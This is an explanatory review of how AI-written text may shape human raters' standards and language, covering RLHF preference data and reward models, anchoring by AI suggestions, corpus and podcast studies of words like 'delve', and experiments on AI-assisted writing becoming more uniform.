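# How AI output changes what human raters judge to be good writing and good answers

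## Human ratings in AI training and how AI output could change them

Human ratings are people's judgements of the quality of a text, an answer or a label. AI companies use these ratings to train new models and to test finished ones. Raters are often contract workers, but chatbot users also act as raters when they click a thumbs-up or pick one of two answers. Many raters now read AI-written text every day and write with AI help, and some see an AI system's suggestion before they give a rating. If this exposure changes what raters consider good, the ratings used to train the next model will partly reflect earlier models.

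### How a rater's choice ends up in a model

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, as part of turning a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and its environment returns a number called the reward, such as a game score. Training then increases that reward. No such number exists for a good explanation or a kind reply. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) therefore replaced the score with a human overseer, who compared two short stretches of the program's behaviour at a time. The aim was to train behaviour the overseer preferred with as few comparisons as possible.

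*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a general assistant, OpenAI's InstructGPT, and its method became standard. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The language model GPT-3 learned from these examples what an answer looks like. The contractors then judged answers.

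Suppose a rater at this stage is comparing two answers to a question about how to sleep better, both taken from the web edition of Lambert's RLHF Book. One is a short plain paragraph that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other, which she picks, has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, bullets for daily habits and a closing line about seeing a clinician.

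This is a preference comparison, and it records the question, the answer she chose and the answer she rejected. Some interfaces also let her grade how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. Her reasons are not recorded. She may have wanted the extra advice, liked the layout, or taken the length as a sign of effort. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which answers got higher ratings for features that nobody had asked the raters to judge. The choice is also relative, so the chosen answer may be a poor one that was paired with a worse one.

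The next step is the reward model, a second model that learns to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score r, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. Suppose raters choose the bulleted answer three times in four. The odds are 3 to 1, and the best-fitting gap is about 1.1. If a later group of raters chooses it nine times in ten, the gap doubles to 2.2, whatever the reason for the stronger preference. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per question by having a contractor rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

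The reward model then takes the rater's place. The assistant answers new questions (for InstructGPT, about 31,000 prompts with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To limit how much training could exploit quirks in the scores, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the assistant's wording departs from that of its earlier version. If bullets raised the score for sleep advice, they may well raise it for answers about dripping taps and tax returns, topics this rater never saw.

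Developers can then repeat the process with new comparisons, a new reward model and more training. Lambert explains that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the current family of models. So the rater's next batch will probably show her pairs of answers from a later version of the model she favoured. Both answers in a pair may have bullets, in which case she can't choose one written as a paragraph.

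Developers have added much to this recipe since 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), covers one-stage methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer. AI models also make many of the comparisons. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison at under a cent, but adds that the leading companies still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists such data among its training material. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers to improve its models through "preference selection", among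 other tasks. Human comparisons matter most where no correct answer exists, such as when someone has to decide which of two explanations is clearer, and this is also where raters' judgements can shift most easily.

Human raters also evaluate the trained models. Ouyang and colleagues used their contractors' ratings as the main measure of InstructGPT's quality, and added ratings from a second group who had produced none of the training data. Adding the second group is a sensible way to check that the model isn't just fitted to the first group's habits, but it would not detect a change in taste that both groups shared.

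### Where earlier models can reach the rater

Calculating scores from ratings assumes that a rater's preferences are fixed and that developers only have to measure them. The scores rest on a theorem, published by von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1947, that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, a single number can represent them, and rational choice means maximizing its expected value. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, objects that raters satisfy essentially none of the conditions, partly because their preferences drift during and after labelling. Grading itself causes some of this drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for the changes people make to their criteria while they grade. People need criteria in order to grade, but they find out what those criteria are by grading. Grading human essays could presumably cause this drift just as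 grading chatbot answers does.

AI could push the drift in a particular direction through four routes. The broadest is everyday reading and writing. The rater reads search summaries and emails that colleagues drafted with a chatbot, and she may have an assistant edit her own prose. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes how model-written language returns to human conversation in this way and may enter what people later say and write. The rating job exposes her more intensively, since she may spend her working day on the answers of one model family. After some months, she may expect a proper answer to have headings and bullets and find a plain paragraph unfinished, but her recorded choices would not show that her standards had changed.

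The remaining ways AI output could affect ratings involve the rating screen. A pre-label is a label that a model proposes before the rater decides. For example, the screen might already mark the bulleted answer as better, and the rater confirms or overrules that choice. The obvious worry is anchoring, in which a value or suggestion seen first pulls later judgement towards it. Psychologists have found it even with irrelevant anchors. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made the idea famous in 1974, described it as a shortcut for making estimates under uncertainty, and a rater who finds the two answers about equally good faces that kind of uncertainty. She might also accept the pre-label because she thinks, reasonably, that the model knows more about sleep than she does, or because accepting takes one click and overruling takes three.

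A reference answer gives a grader the standard for judging other answers, but she still makes the judgment herself. If a model wrote the reference and it happens to mention morning light, she may mark the plain paragraph down for leaving that out, even though the person who asked the question might never have missed it.

An AI critique, a model-written list of flaws, influences what the rater pays attention to. Suppose the critique of the paragraph correctly lists two omissions, advice on alcohol and any mention of doctors. The rater now weighs these omissions, which she would otherwise have passed over, but nobody has pointed out that the bulleted answer takes much longer to read.

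Developers also use model output well beyond these cases. Lambert describes it as used in every stage of later training, from writing the questions to labelling the preferences. But a developer who lets a model make the whole comparison has a different problem, because there is no human rater whose criteria could change.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that exposure to model output gradually changes what people find desirable, so that models and preferences evolve together. This assumption is plausible but quite strong, and evidence that seems to support it may support only a weaker claim.

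We can model a rater's verdict as a weighted sum of the text's features, such as accuracy, brevity, or the use of bullets. A criterion is a feature together with the weight the rater gives it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. Real raters are far less systematic, but the model helps distinguish four claims.

The most modest claim is that raters like model style. In the picture, this means the weight on bullets is positive. To establish it, a researcher needs comparisons in which raters do not know who or what wrote each text and only the style differs. Otherwise the bulleted sleep advice may win because it contains more advice. Even a clean result gives the weight at only one moment, so it leaves open whether the rater liked bullets just as much in 2015.

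Another claim is that an AI suggestion on the screen changes how a rater judges that item. The suggestion raises one answer's score while it is displayed, but the weight the rater gives each quality can stay the same. The right test is an experiment that randomly shows the suggestion to some raters and not others or, better, marks the paragraph as the winner for one group and the bulleted answer for another. A difference between the groups does not by itself show harm, since a rater who learns of a real error should change her mind. To show harm, the experiment must include items on which the AI is wrong, and raters must do worse on those items with its help than without it. This is called over-reliance, and it can happen without changing a rater's idea of a good answer.

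Carry-over is the claim that exposure to AI output changes how much weight raters give to different qualities, so that their later judgements shift even without AI help. To show this, researchers have to assign the exposure at random, take the AI away, and have people rate material they have not seen before. Ratings from before the exposure help, as do control items, which are unchanged texts repeated later to show whether the rater's judgements have moved. Researchers should also test after a delay, because an effect that fades within hours would hardly count as a new standard. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the difficulty that when people revise their criteria after seeing outputs, the criteria may have drifted or the people may just be responding to those particular outputs. Researchers can test which it is by using new items on new topics. They also need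 to check whether the rater has merely learned a fact. If a chatbot taught her that alcohol matters for sleep and she now penalises sleep advice that omits it, she knows more but may not value completeness any more than before.

The broadest claim is that the norms of a whole community change, so that teachers, editors or raters in general come to expect something different. The best evidence for this would be judgements of the same texts by comparable groups of people, year after year, ideally in communities that took up AI at different times. Word counts from published writing are easier to get but are less direct evidence, because they measure what people produce, and a phrase may be in an article because an AI assistant put it there. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* distinguishes such direct assistance from internalization, in which people have adopted the phrase themselves. Norms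 can also change without any individual changing their mind, if new raters with different habits replace the old ones or a company rewrites its rating instructions. Repeated tests of the same people would miss both.

Only carry-over and a shift in norms count as adopting new criteria, because a rater keeps applying a criterion to later texts. A rater who likes model style may already have had that taste, and one who follows a suggestion may stop when the suggestion is gone. A new criterion can also count against AI. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* allows that people may come to recognise the most concentrated AI forms and that the effect of exposure may then reverse. A rater who marks down bullet points because they remind her of a chatbot is using a criterion she could not have had before chatbots, so her ratings reflect the influence of earlier models too.

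These distinctions make no difference to the reward model, because a click enters the data in the same form whether the rater was following a pre-label or a changed taste. They do matter for the remedy. A company can prevent anchoring by hiding the suggestion until the rater has decided, but that doesn't help when the rater has already absorbed the AI's standard.

### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation for why raters and models might agree about style is that the models learned it from the raters. Lambert explains why RLHF makes responses longer in this way. Many users prefer a long, complete answer to a terse one, perhaps because it feels more thorough when they judge quickly, and training matches the average preference of many raters. He illustrates the change by comparing how two versions of one model, Tülu 3, explain RLHF. The version without preference training answers in four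 paragraphs of prose, while the version with it gives similar information in numbered points and bulleted lists under bold headings. The example shows that the formatting enters during preference training, but not whose preferences put it there. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly link learning from human feedback to the words that models overuse.

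On this account, the bulleted sleep advice that the rater picks reflects what raters already wanted. A match between human ratings and model style therefore doesn't show which came first. Ratings from before chatbots would help show this, as would ratings from AI-naive raters, people with little or no previous exposure to AI output. But such people probably now differ from everyone else in age, work and many other ways. Randomly assigning exposure avoids that problem.

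The two accounts can both be true. The exposure account depends on the rival's first step, because models had to learn some taste from raters before their output could influence raters' taste. The accounts differ on what happens next. Training optimizes an imperfect score and tends to overshoot, so a mild preference for structure among raters can lead models to use bullet points in everything they write. If raters then began to expect bullet points everywhere, their original taste would not explain that expectation.

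## Corpus studies of AI-typical words in writing and speech

Words are the easiest part of model style to count. Researchers have counted them in corpora, which are large dated collections of texts or transcribed recordings, including scientific papers, news articles, web pages and podcasts. The most famous word in this research is "delve", a slightly literary verb that ChatGPT put into much of the prose it edited after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. If people now say "delve" more often when no AI is helping them, then models have influenced human language as well as being influenced by it. That increase would not show whether people also think better of texts that contain the word.

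### How to find the words and measure a change

Researchers first need a list of words that models use more than people do. Many take theirs from earlier papers, but a cleaner way is to give a model and a human the same task and count the words each uses. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, did this with news sentences from 2020 and 2021. He cut each sentence in half, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini continue the first half, and compared twelve words of its continuation with twelve words of the journalist's original. In 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human continuations and 5,180 of the model's.

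Juzek turned such counts into a score. If c is the number of continuations that contain a word and N is the number of continuations, the word's prevalence is (c + ½) / (N + 1), and the log prevalence ratio is

LPR = ln(prevalence in model text / prevalence in human text)

A word that the model and the journalists use equally often scores zero. "Emphasize" scores 5.75, meaning it was about 314 times as common in the model's text. The added half keeps the ratio finite for words like "additionally", which the model used 421 times and the journalists never used.

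The next step is to track the listed words in material from before and after ChatGPT's release. A rise alone proves little because word use changes for many reasons, so the researcher must also estimate how often the words would have appeared without ChatGPT. One option is to project each word's earlier trend forward and treat anything above it as excess. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for excess words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They estimated that authors had run at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts through a language model, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

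The other option is to use control words. These can be synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", or words that models and people use equally often. Synonyms track the topic, but ChatGPT may affect them too. If speakers replace "explore" with "delve", the control falls and the effect looks bigger than it is. If ChatGPT makes related words more common too, the control rises and hides the effect.

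### Written text

The largest changes are in academic writing. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked twelve terms across six scholarly databases and found increases of about 1,500% for "delve", 1,000% for "underscore" and 700% for "intricate". Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They found that 11 of the 17 AI-typical words they took from an existing list more than doubled between 2021–2022 and 2024, while five ordinary connectives stayed flat or declined. The rise was almost as large in papers that never mention language models, so researchers quoting chatbots can't explain it.

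But some of the change at CHI began before ChatGPT could have caused it. The share of long words started rising around 2021, and authors could not have used ChatGPT for papers published before 2024. Counts of single words can also mislead. "Tapestry", which is also on the list, peaked in 1995, when people were writing papers about a filtering system of that name.

The shift in news is smaller. Juzek took the twenty most overused nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each of 34 languages and compared their frequency in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. These AI-typical words became 15.1% more frequent on average, while twenty control words per language became 4.5% less frequent. The AI-typical words increased in 26 languages, including English (up 25.5%), German (up 70.8%) and Romanian (up 88.9%). They decreased in the other eight, including Persian (down 33.2%), Japanese (down 29.9%) and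 Korean (down 22.2%). All 34 changes are statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with billions of words.

The decreases in Persian and Japanese are awkward, but they could come from changes in the corpus. Juzek points out that its mix of news sites changes from year to year, and he can't correct for this because the sentences aren't labeled by source. The same problem could explain part of the increase in Romanian. The results for the ten languages with data back to 2012 are more reassuring. In those languages, the words he tracked were fairly steady until 2021, with slight rises in places, and climbed more steeply after 2022. "AI-typical" also partly means "typical of OpenAI's models". Juzek's English word ranking correlated at 0.85 with one from Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only at 0.46 with one from Google's Gemini.

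The best figures for the web as a whole come from the Pew Research Center. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected 490,000 English-language pages from archive snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through Open Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. The detector's mistakes seem too few to matter much here, since it flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021, and most of those were presumably false alarms.

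Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 AI-typical words and phrases, among them "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, these rose from 11.9 to 26.0 uses per 10,000 words, with most of the increase coming by the second half of 2023. Over the same period, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction from 0.9 to 2.4. The counts cover only pages published after ChatGPT came out, so they have no earlier baseline. The list also includes everyday words like "key" and "essential", which probably make up much of the total.

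The Pew study also shows why word frequencies in written text are such weak evidence of changes in people's own word use. Suppose human writers use a word once per 10,000 words and a model uses it 11 times. If the model's share of all text rises from zero to 10%, the word's overall rate doubles to 2 per 10,000 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2), even though no human uses it more often. In real documents the two sources are harder to separate, because a scientist may write a paragraph, ask a chatbot to polish it and keep most of the suggestions.

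Kousha and Thelwall checked how often AI-typical terms appear together in the full text of the same paper, and "underscore" had the strongest tendency to do so. One would expect such clustering if a model had written or edited whole passages, while words that people pick up one at a time should be more scattered. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that many authors keep a model's "underscore" because it sounds right in an academic sentence. Those authors would be exercising some judgement, but only after the model had suggested the word.

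### Unscripted speech

Two groups of researchers studied podcasts because people can't paste a chatbot's wording into unrehearsed conversation. The words they use there come from their own vocabulary, however they learned them.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, totaling 22.1 million words. They chose these subjects because the speakers were likely to have seen a lot of AI output. From each podcast, they took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, excluding 2022 itself. They looked for 34 words whose use had risen sharply in scientific writing, counting a word separately for each part of speech, and found 20 of them.

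| Word | Uses per million, before 2022 | Uses per million, after 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141%* |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140%* |
| meticulous | 0.46 | 1.03 | +126% |
| strategically | 1.74 | 3.27 | +88%* |
| garner | 1.01 | 1.55 | +54% |
| notable | 2.47 | 3.79 | +53% |
| intricate | 2.75 | 4.04 | +47% |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37%* |
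| advancement | 4.03 | 5.25 | +30% |
| significant | 39.74 | 46.63 | +17%* |
| showcase (verb) | 1.37 | 1.46 | +6% |
| comprehend | 3.66 | 3.79 | +3% |
| pivotal | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0% |
| potential (noun) | 33.51 | 32.52 | −3% |
| emphasize | 18.22 | 17.47 | −4% |
| potential (adjective) | 33.79 | 29.68 | −12% |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18%* |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25%* |
| groundbreaking | 3.20 | 1.89 | −41% |

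*Statistically significant at the 5% level, without correction for testing many words.

Fourteen of the words rose in frequency and six fell. Anderson and colleagues averaged the changes on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to words they could measure more precisely, and got 0.210, an increase of about 23%. For 87 synonyms, the same calculation gave 0.033, an increase of about 3%, which they could not distinguish from no change.

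The average is more trustworthy than the figures for individual words. "Boast" more than doubled, but only from about 9 uses to about 23. "Delve" rose from roughly 31 uses to 50, too few to rule out chance. "Align" may have risen because people on technology podcasts now talk a lot about aligning AI with human values. The corpus matched the number of episodes in each period but not their length, and Lex Fridman's interview show supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% after. Some episodes also contain scripted advertisements. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open because many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and they don't expect their results to hold for English speakers in general.

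Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, told Scientific American that about a year after ChatGPT came out he noticed himself using "delve" more. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), his group's study, has since been extended to April 2026 and now covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes. To keep scripted material out, the group required at least two speakers taking turns and trained a classifier to recognise the hesitations, repetitions and filler words of spontaneous talk. The classifier agreed with human listeners about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes probably remain.

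Yakura and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo polish scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the edited versions. "Delve" ranked first. They then built what economists call a synthetic control for each word, a forecast of how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. For "delve", they took 100 other words whose use in podcasts had followed a similar path during the six years before ChatGPT's release. They excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, along with any that the models noticeably over- or underused. The forecast was a weighted mix of the remaining words, chosen to match the past use of "delve" as closely as possible.

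In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than forecast between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Yakura and colleagues ran the same procedure on each of 100 control words, and none deviated from its forecast as much as "delve" did (p = 0.010). The increase was 32% in education podcasts, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and 31% in business podcasts. It was only 9% in a sample across all categories, and in sports podcasts use fell by 7%. Removing the ten science and technology shows that said "delve" most made almost no difference.

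The result doesn't depend on one word. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of the ranking, 28 rose relative to their forecasts (13 clearly) and 8 fell (2 clearly). The typical word in this group peaked at about 50% above its forecast, which somewhat overstates the rise because it uses each word's highest point. On average, growth in these words sped up by 0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale per year, or roughly 7% a year. Words that the models avoided did not become rarer in speech.

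Yakura and colleagues tested whether use of these words was already accelerating before ChatGPT, which might simply have learned the trend. They repeated the calculation as if ChatGPT had been released in other months. For the 28 false dates whose 18-month follow-up ended before the real release, the average change in growth was close to zero (0.0004). The change was 0.033 at the real release date and peaked at 0.042 for a false date of September 2023, which fits a habit that took time to spread. None of the 28 earlier dates produced a change as large as the real one, which gives p = 0.034, the lowest value possible with 28 dates. Their follow-up periods overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests, but the result is still evidence against a trend that had been building steadily for years.

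The method still assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the control words, which Yakura and colleagues admit they can't guarantee. If ChatGPT changed everyone's vocabulary a little, the comparison would only show that the words it overused rose more than the words it used about as often as people did, but that would be enough to show influence. They found a similar pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, which is weaker evidence because academics often read from notes.

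"Underscore" has become more common in CHI papers but not in recorded speech. Its use in the papers rose from 0.12 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 1.23 in 2026. Anderson and colleagues did not find the verb once in 22 million words of podcasts. Of the twelve words whose use changed most in Yakura's much larger collection, only "underscore" became less common. Researchers seem mostly to have let a model write the word in their papers, rather than taken it up themselves.

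### Picking up words from a chatbot

Researchers can't tell from podcasts whether a speaker picked up "meticulous" from a chatbot or from a colleague, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", chosen at random for each player. After twelve rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

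This meets most of the conditions for showing carry-over, but in word use rather than in ratings. The delay was only a few minutes, though, and people copy each other's words in conversation to a similar degree. Yakura and colleagues also chose pairs of common words with no real difference in formality, so the players lost nothing by switching, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" is easier than starting to say "delve" to friends.

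### The fall of "delve"

Kosch and colleagues found that the rate of "delve" in CHI papers rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. In preprint abstracts, according to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), "delve" and "intricate" began to decline after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as signs of AI use. Use of "delve" also fell in the podcasts after peaking in the middle of 2024. In the last six months of recordings, it was 15% below forecast in science and technology shows and 35% below in the general sample.

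The models' use of "delve" also changed. When GPT-3.5 polished a scientific abstract, the odds that the new version contained "delve" were about 380 times the odds for the original. Yakura and colleagues put the figure at 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which uses the word less than human scientists do. This change could explain the word's whole decline in written text, even if no author began avoiding it. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) suggests that such terms may decline because authors avoid words that have become notorious, because models no longer produce them, or because authors switch to other models.

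Speech helps to tell these explanations apart. Speakers' use of "delve" fell below its old level, and the decline began when GPT-4o, which still heavily overused the word, was the standard free model. If people had simply stopped meeting "delve" in chatbot answers, their use of it should only have returned to the old level. Yakura and colleagues think speakers started avoiding the word because it had come to suggest that its user leans on AI, which seems likelier. If so, the same exposure can first make a word more common and then make people wary of it.

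Notoriety doesn't always reduce use in print. Em dashes are widely known as a sign of AI, yet Pew's count of them more than doubled between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. In the podcasts, the less notorious words "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still above forecast after "delve" had dropped.

People can avoid writing like AI when they try. In her master's thesis, *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) had participants edit a news article so that it would read as more human than a simulated AI model's writing. Each edited version went to the next participant, who had to do the same against a model that had supposedly learned the earlier techniques. By their own judgement, participants succeeded in every planned round, though the vocabulary of the texts became less varied. She had told them to avoid sounding like AI, so the experiment doesn't show how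 many writers would do so without being told.

### Why using a word is different from valuing it

Podcast transcripts show which words people use, but a word can become more frequent simply because it comes to mind faster. Yakura and colleagues explain their results by saying that repetition strengthens a word in memory, so speakers use it without noticing. This can happen without speakers thinking that "meticulous" is a better word than "careful", or that an essay containing it deserves a higher mark.

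The picture-guessing experiment comes closest to measuring a preference. At the end, players saw pictures and chose which of two words they would rather use for each. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But they were choosing words for their own use, and did not rate whether the chatbot's words made someone else's description better.

Juzek suggests that people who keep meeting AI-typical words find them easier to process and therefore more acceptable. This fits psychologists' work on mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* similarly suggests that some authors, especially in non-English-speaking countries, adopt a term because they keep seeing it in papers and come to consider it acceptable. Both ideas are reasonable, but word counts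 can't test them.

Word frequency may even be a poor guide to the direction of a change in taste. A podcast guest who said "delve" in 2023 may have had no opinion of the word. If she avoids it in 2025 because it sounds like ChatGPT, she now has a criterion for judging words, but it appears in the corpus only as the absence of "delve".

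## Studies of people writing and reviewing with AI help

Other researchers have looked beyond vocabulary and compared entire texts written with and without AI help, and a few have asked the writers what they thought of the result. Most find that AI help makes texts more alike. There is much less evidence on whether it changes the writers' own standards, because hardly anyone has tested people after taking the AI away.

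### Styles move closer together

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets in three studies. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version in 2026. The first study measured how much writers differ in the complexity of their prose. The researchers calculated five features of each text, including the share of distinct words, the number of words that occur only once and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then computed the variance of each feature across all texts from the same month and averaged the five results. A lower average means that the texts are more alike on these features, whether their prose is simple or elaborate.

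The study covered 318,490 short stories from a Reddit forum, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. Variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release. It was already falling among the abstracts, and then fell almost three times as fast. Among the Reddit stories, it began to fall slowly. Among the news articles, it dropped at once, which is surprisingly quick if journalists taking up a new tool caused the drop.

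The researchers also tested whether a detector's estimate of the share of AI-written texts helped predict variance in later months. It did for the abstracts and stories, but not for the news. The Reddit result is shaky because the test used data from the previous 20 months, which meant fitting 41 coefficients to 62 months of data.

Sourati and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an experiment. They took 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 stories written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rephrase them or correct their grammar. The study's best-known figure, a 21% to 50% fall in variance, comes from these rewrites, not from the texts people published. The largest fall, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and dataset. When Llama 3 corrected the abstracts, variance rose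 by 23%, though that could be chance.

Few people run everything they write through one model, so the real effect should be smaller than when a model rewrites every text. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that AI rewriting weakened the traces of an author's native language in research abstracts more than they weakened between the years before chatbots and the years after.

In their second study, Sourati and colleagues used texts whose authors' age, politics, personality or moral values were known, such as speeches in Congress and student essays. They trained programs to predict these traits from the original texts, then tested them on AI-rewritten versions. Accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected by chance. The wrong predictions tended towards authors who were older, male, Democratic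 and less empathetic. Some of the loss may have occurred because the programs had never seen AI-edited prose in training.

The third study, the weakest of the three, looked for the cues that had disappeared. Women in the sample used more words for negative emotions than men, and rewriting cut that difference by almost two thirds. But some other links the researchers count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which took it from barely significant to just short of significance.

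### How average quality can hold while variety falls

These findings concern complexity and personal cues, and nobody rated how good the texts were. Writing can become less varied without becoming worse. Suppose five people write advice on how to sleep better, and a rater gives their texts 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 out of ten. The mean is 6 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 4. Each writer then has a chatbot polish the text, which raises the lowest mark to 4, lowers the highest to 8 and leaves the others unchanged. The mean is still 6, but the variance has fallen by 50% to 2. If the chatbot had also raised every mark by a point, the mean would have risen to 7 and the variance would still be 2.

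Scores can also hide how similar texts are to each other. Five texts might all earn a 7 for different reasons, or because they are nearly identical. A rater who sees them one at a time cannot detect this similarity, and neither can a reward model trained on her choices.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment with short fiction that found both effects. The researchers asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

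Raters judged the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, which here meant suitable for the audience and promising as a book. They also found these stories better written and more enjoyable. The gains went almost entirely to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, while high scorers' stories were about as good with AI ideas as without. The stories in both AI groups also resembled each other more than the unaided stories did, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among the unaided stories.

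Doshi and Hauser also asked raters how much each story had changed what they expected of future stories, and the ratings were higher for stories from the five-idea group. This suggests one way AI-assisted work could raise or change a reader's standards. But the question was meant to measure how fresh a story felt, and nobody checked whether these raters went on to judge other stories differently.

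Later experiments mostly agree that working with AI reduces variety. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. It found a small but statistically significant tendency for AI users' work to be more alike, which publication bias did not explain. The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than when they could list whatever came to mind. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the pattern also appeared outside the laboratory, such as in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, though only a few studies covered this.

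### Satisfied with less of their own voice

In the story experiment, writers rated their own work about the same whether or not they could get AI ideas, even though outside readers preferred the stories from the AI groups. The writers may not have noticed the improvement, or may have given themselves no credit for the part that came from GPT-4. They may also have compared their stories with the AI ideas they saw, which would be a higher standard. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

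In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Of those with access, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and used the chatbot for arguments or advice, if at all. The other 27 had it generate much of the essay. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a chatbot rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them.

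The study doesn't show that the heavy users had stopped caring about voice. The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, and people who never cared much about voice would be the most likely to let it write for them. The stakes were also low, since each participant earned $8 to write about a stock question. A writer might accept a generic essay for this task and still insist on her own voice in a wedding speech. And with only 27 heavy users, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

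The same problem affects the finding that the share of essays taking no side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. A model trained to be even-handed may have made their essays more neutral, but people with no firm view on money and happiness may also have been more willing to let AI write the essay.

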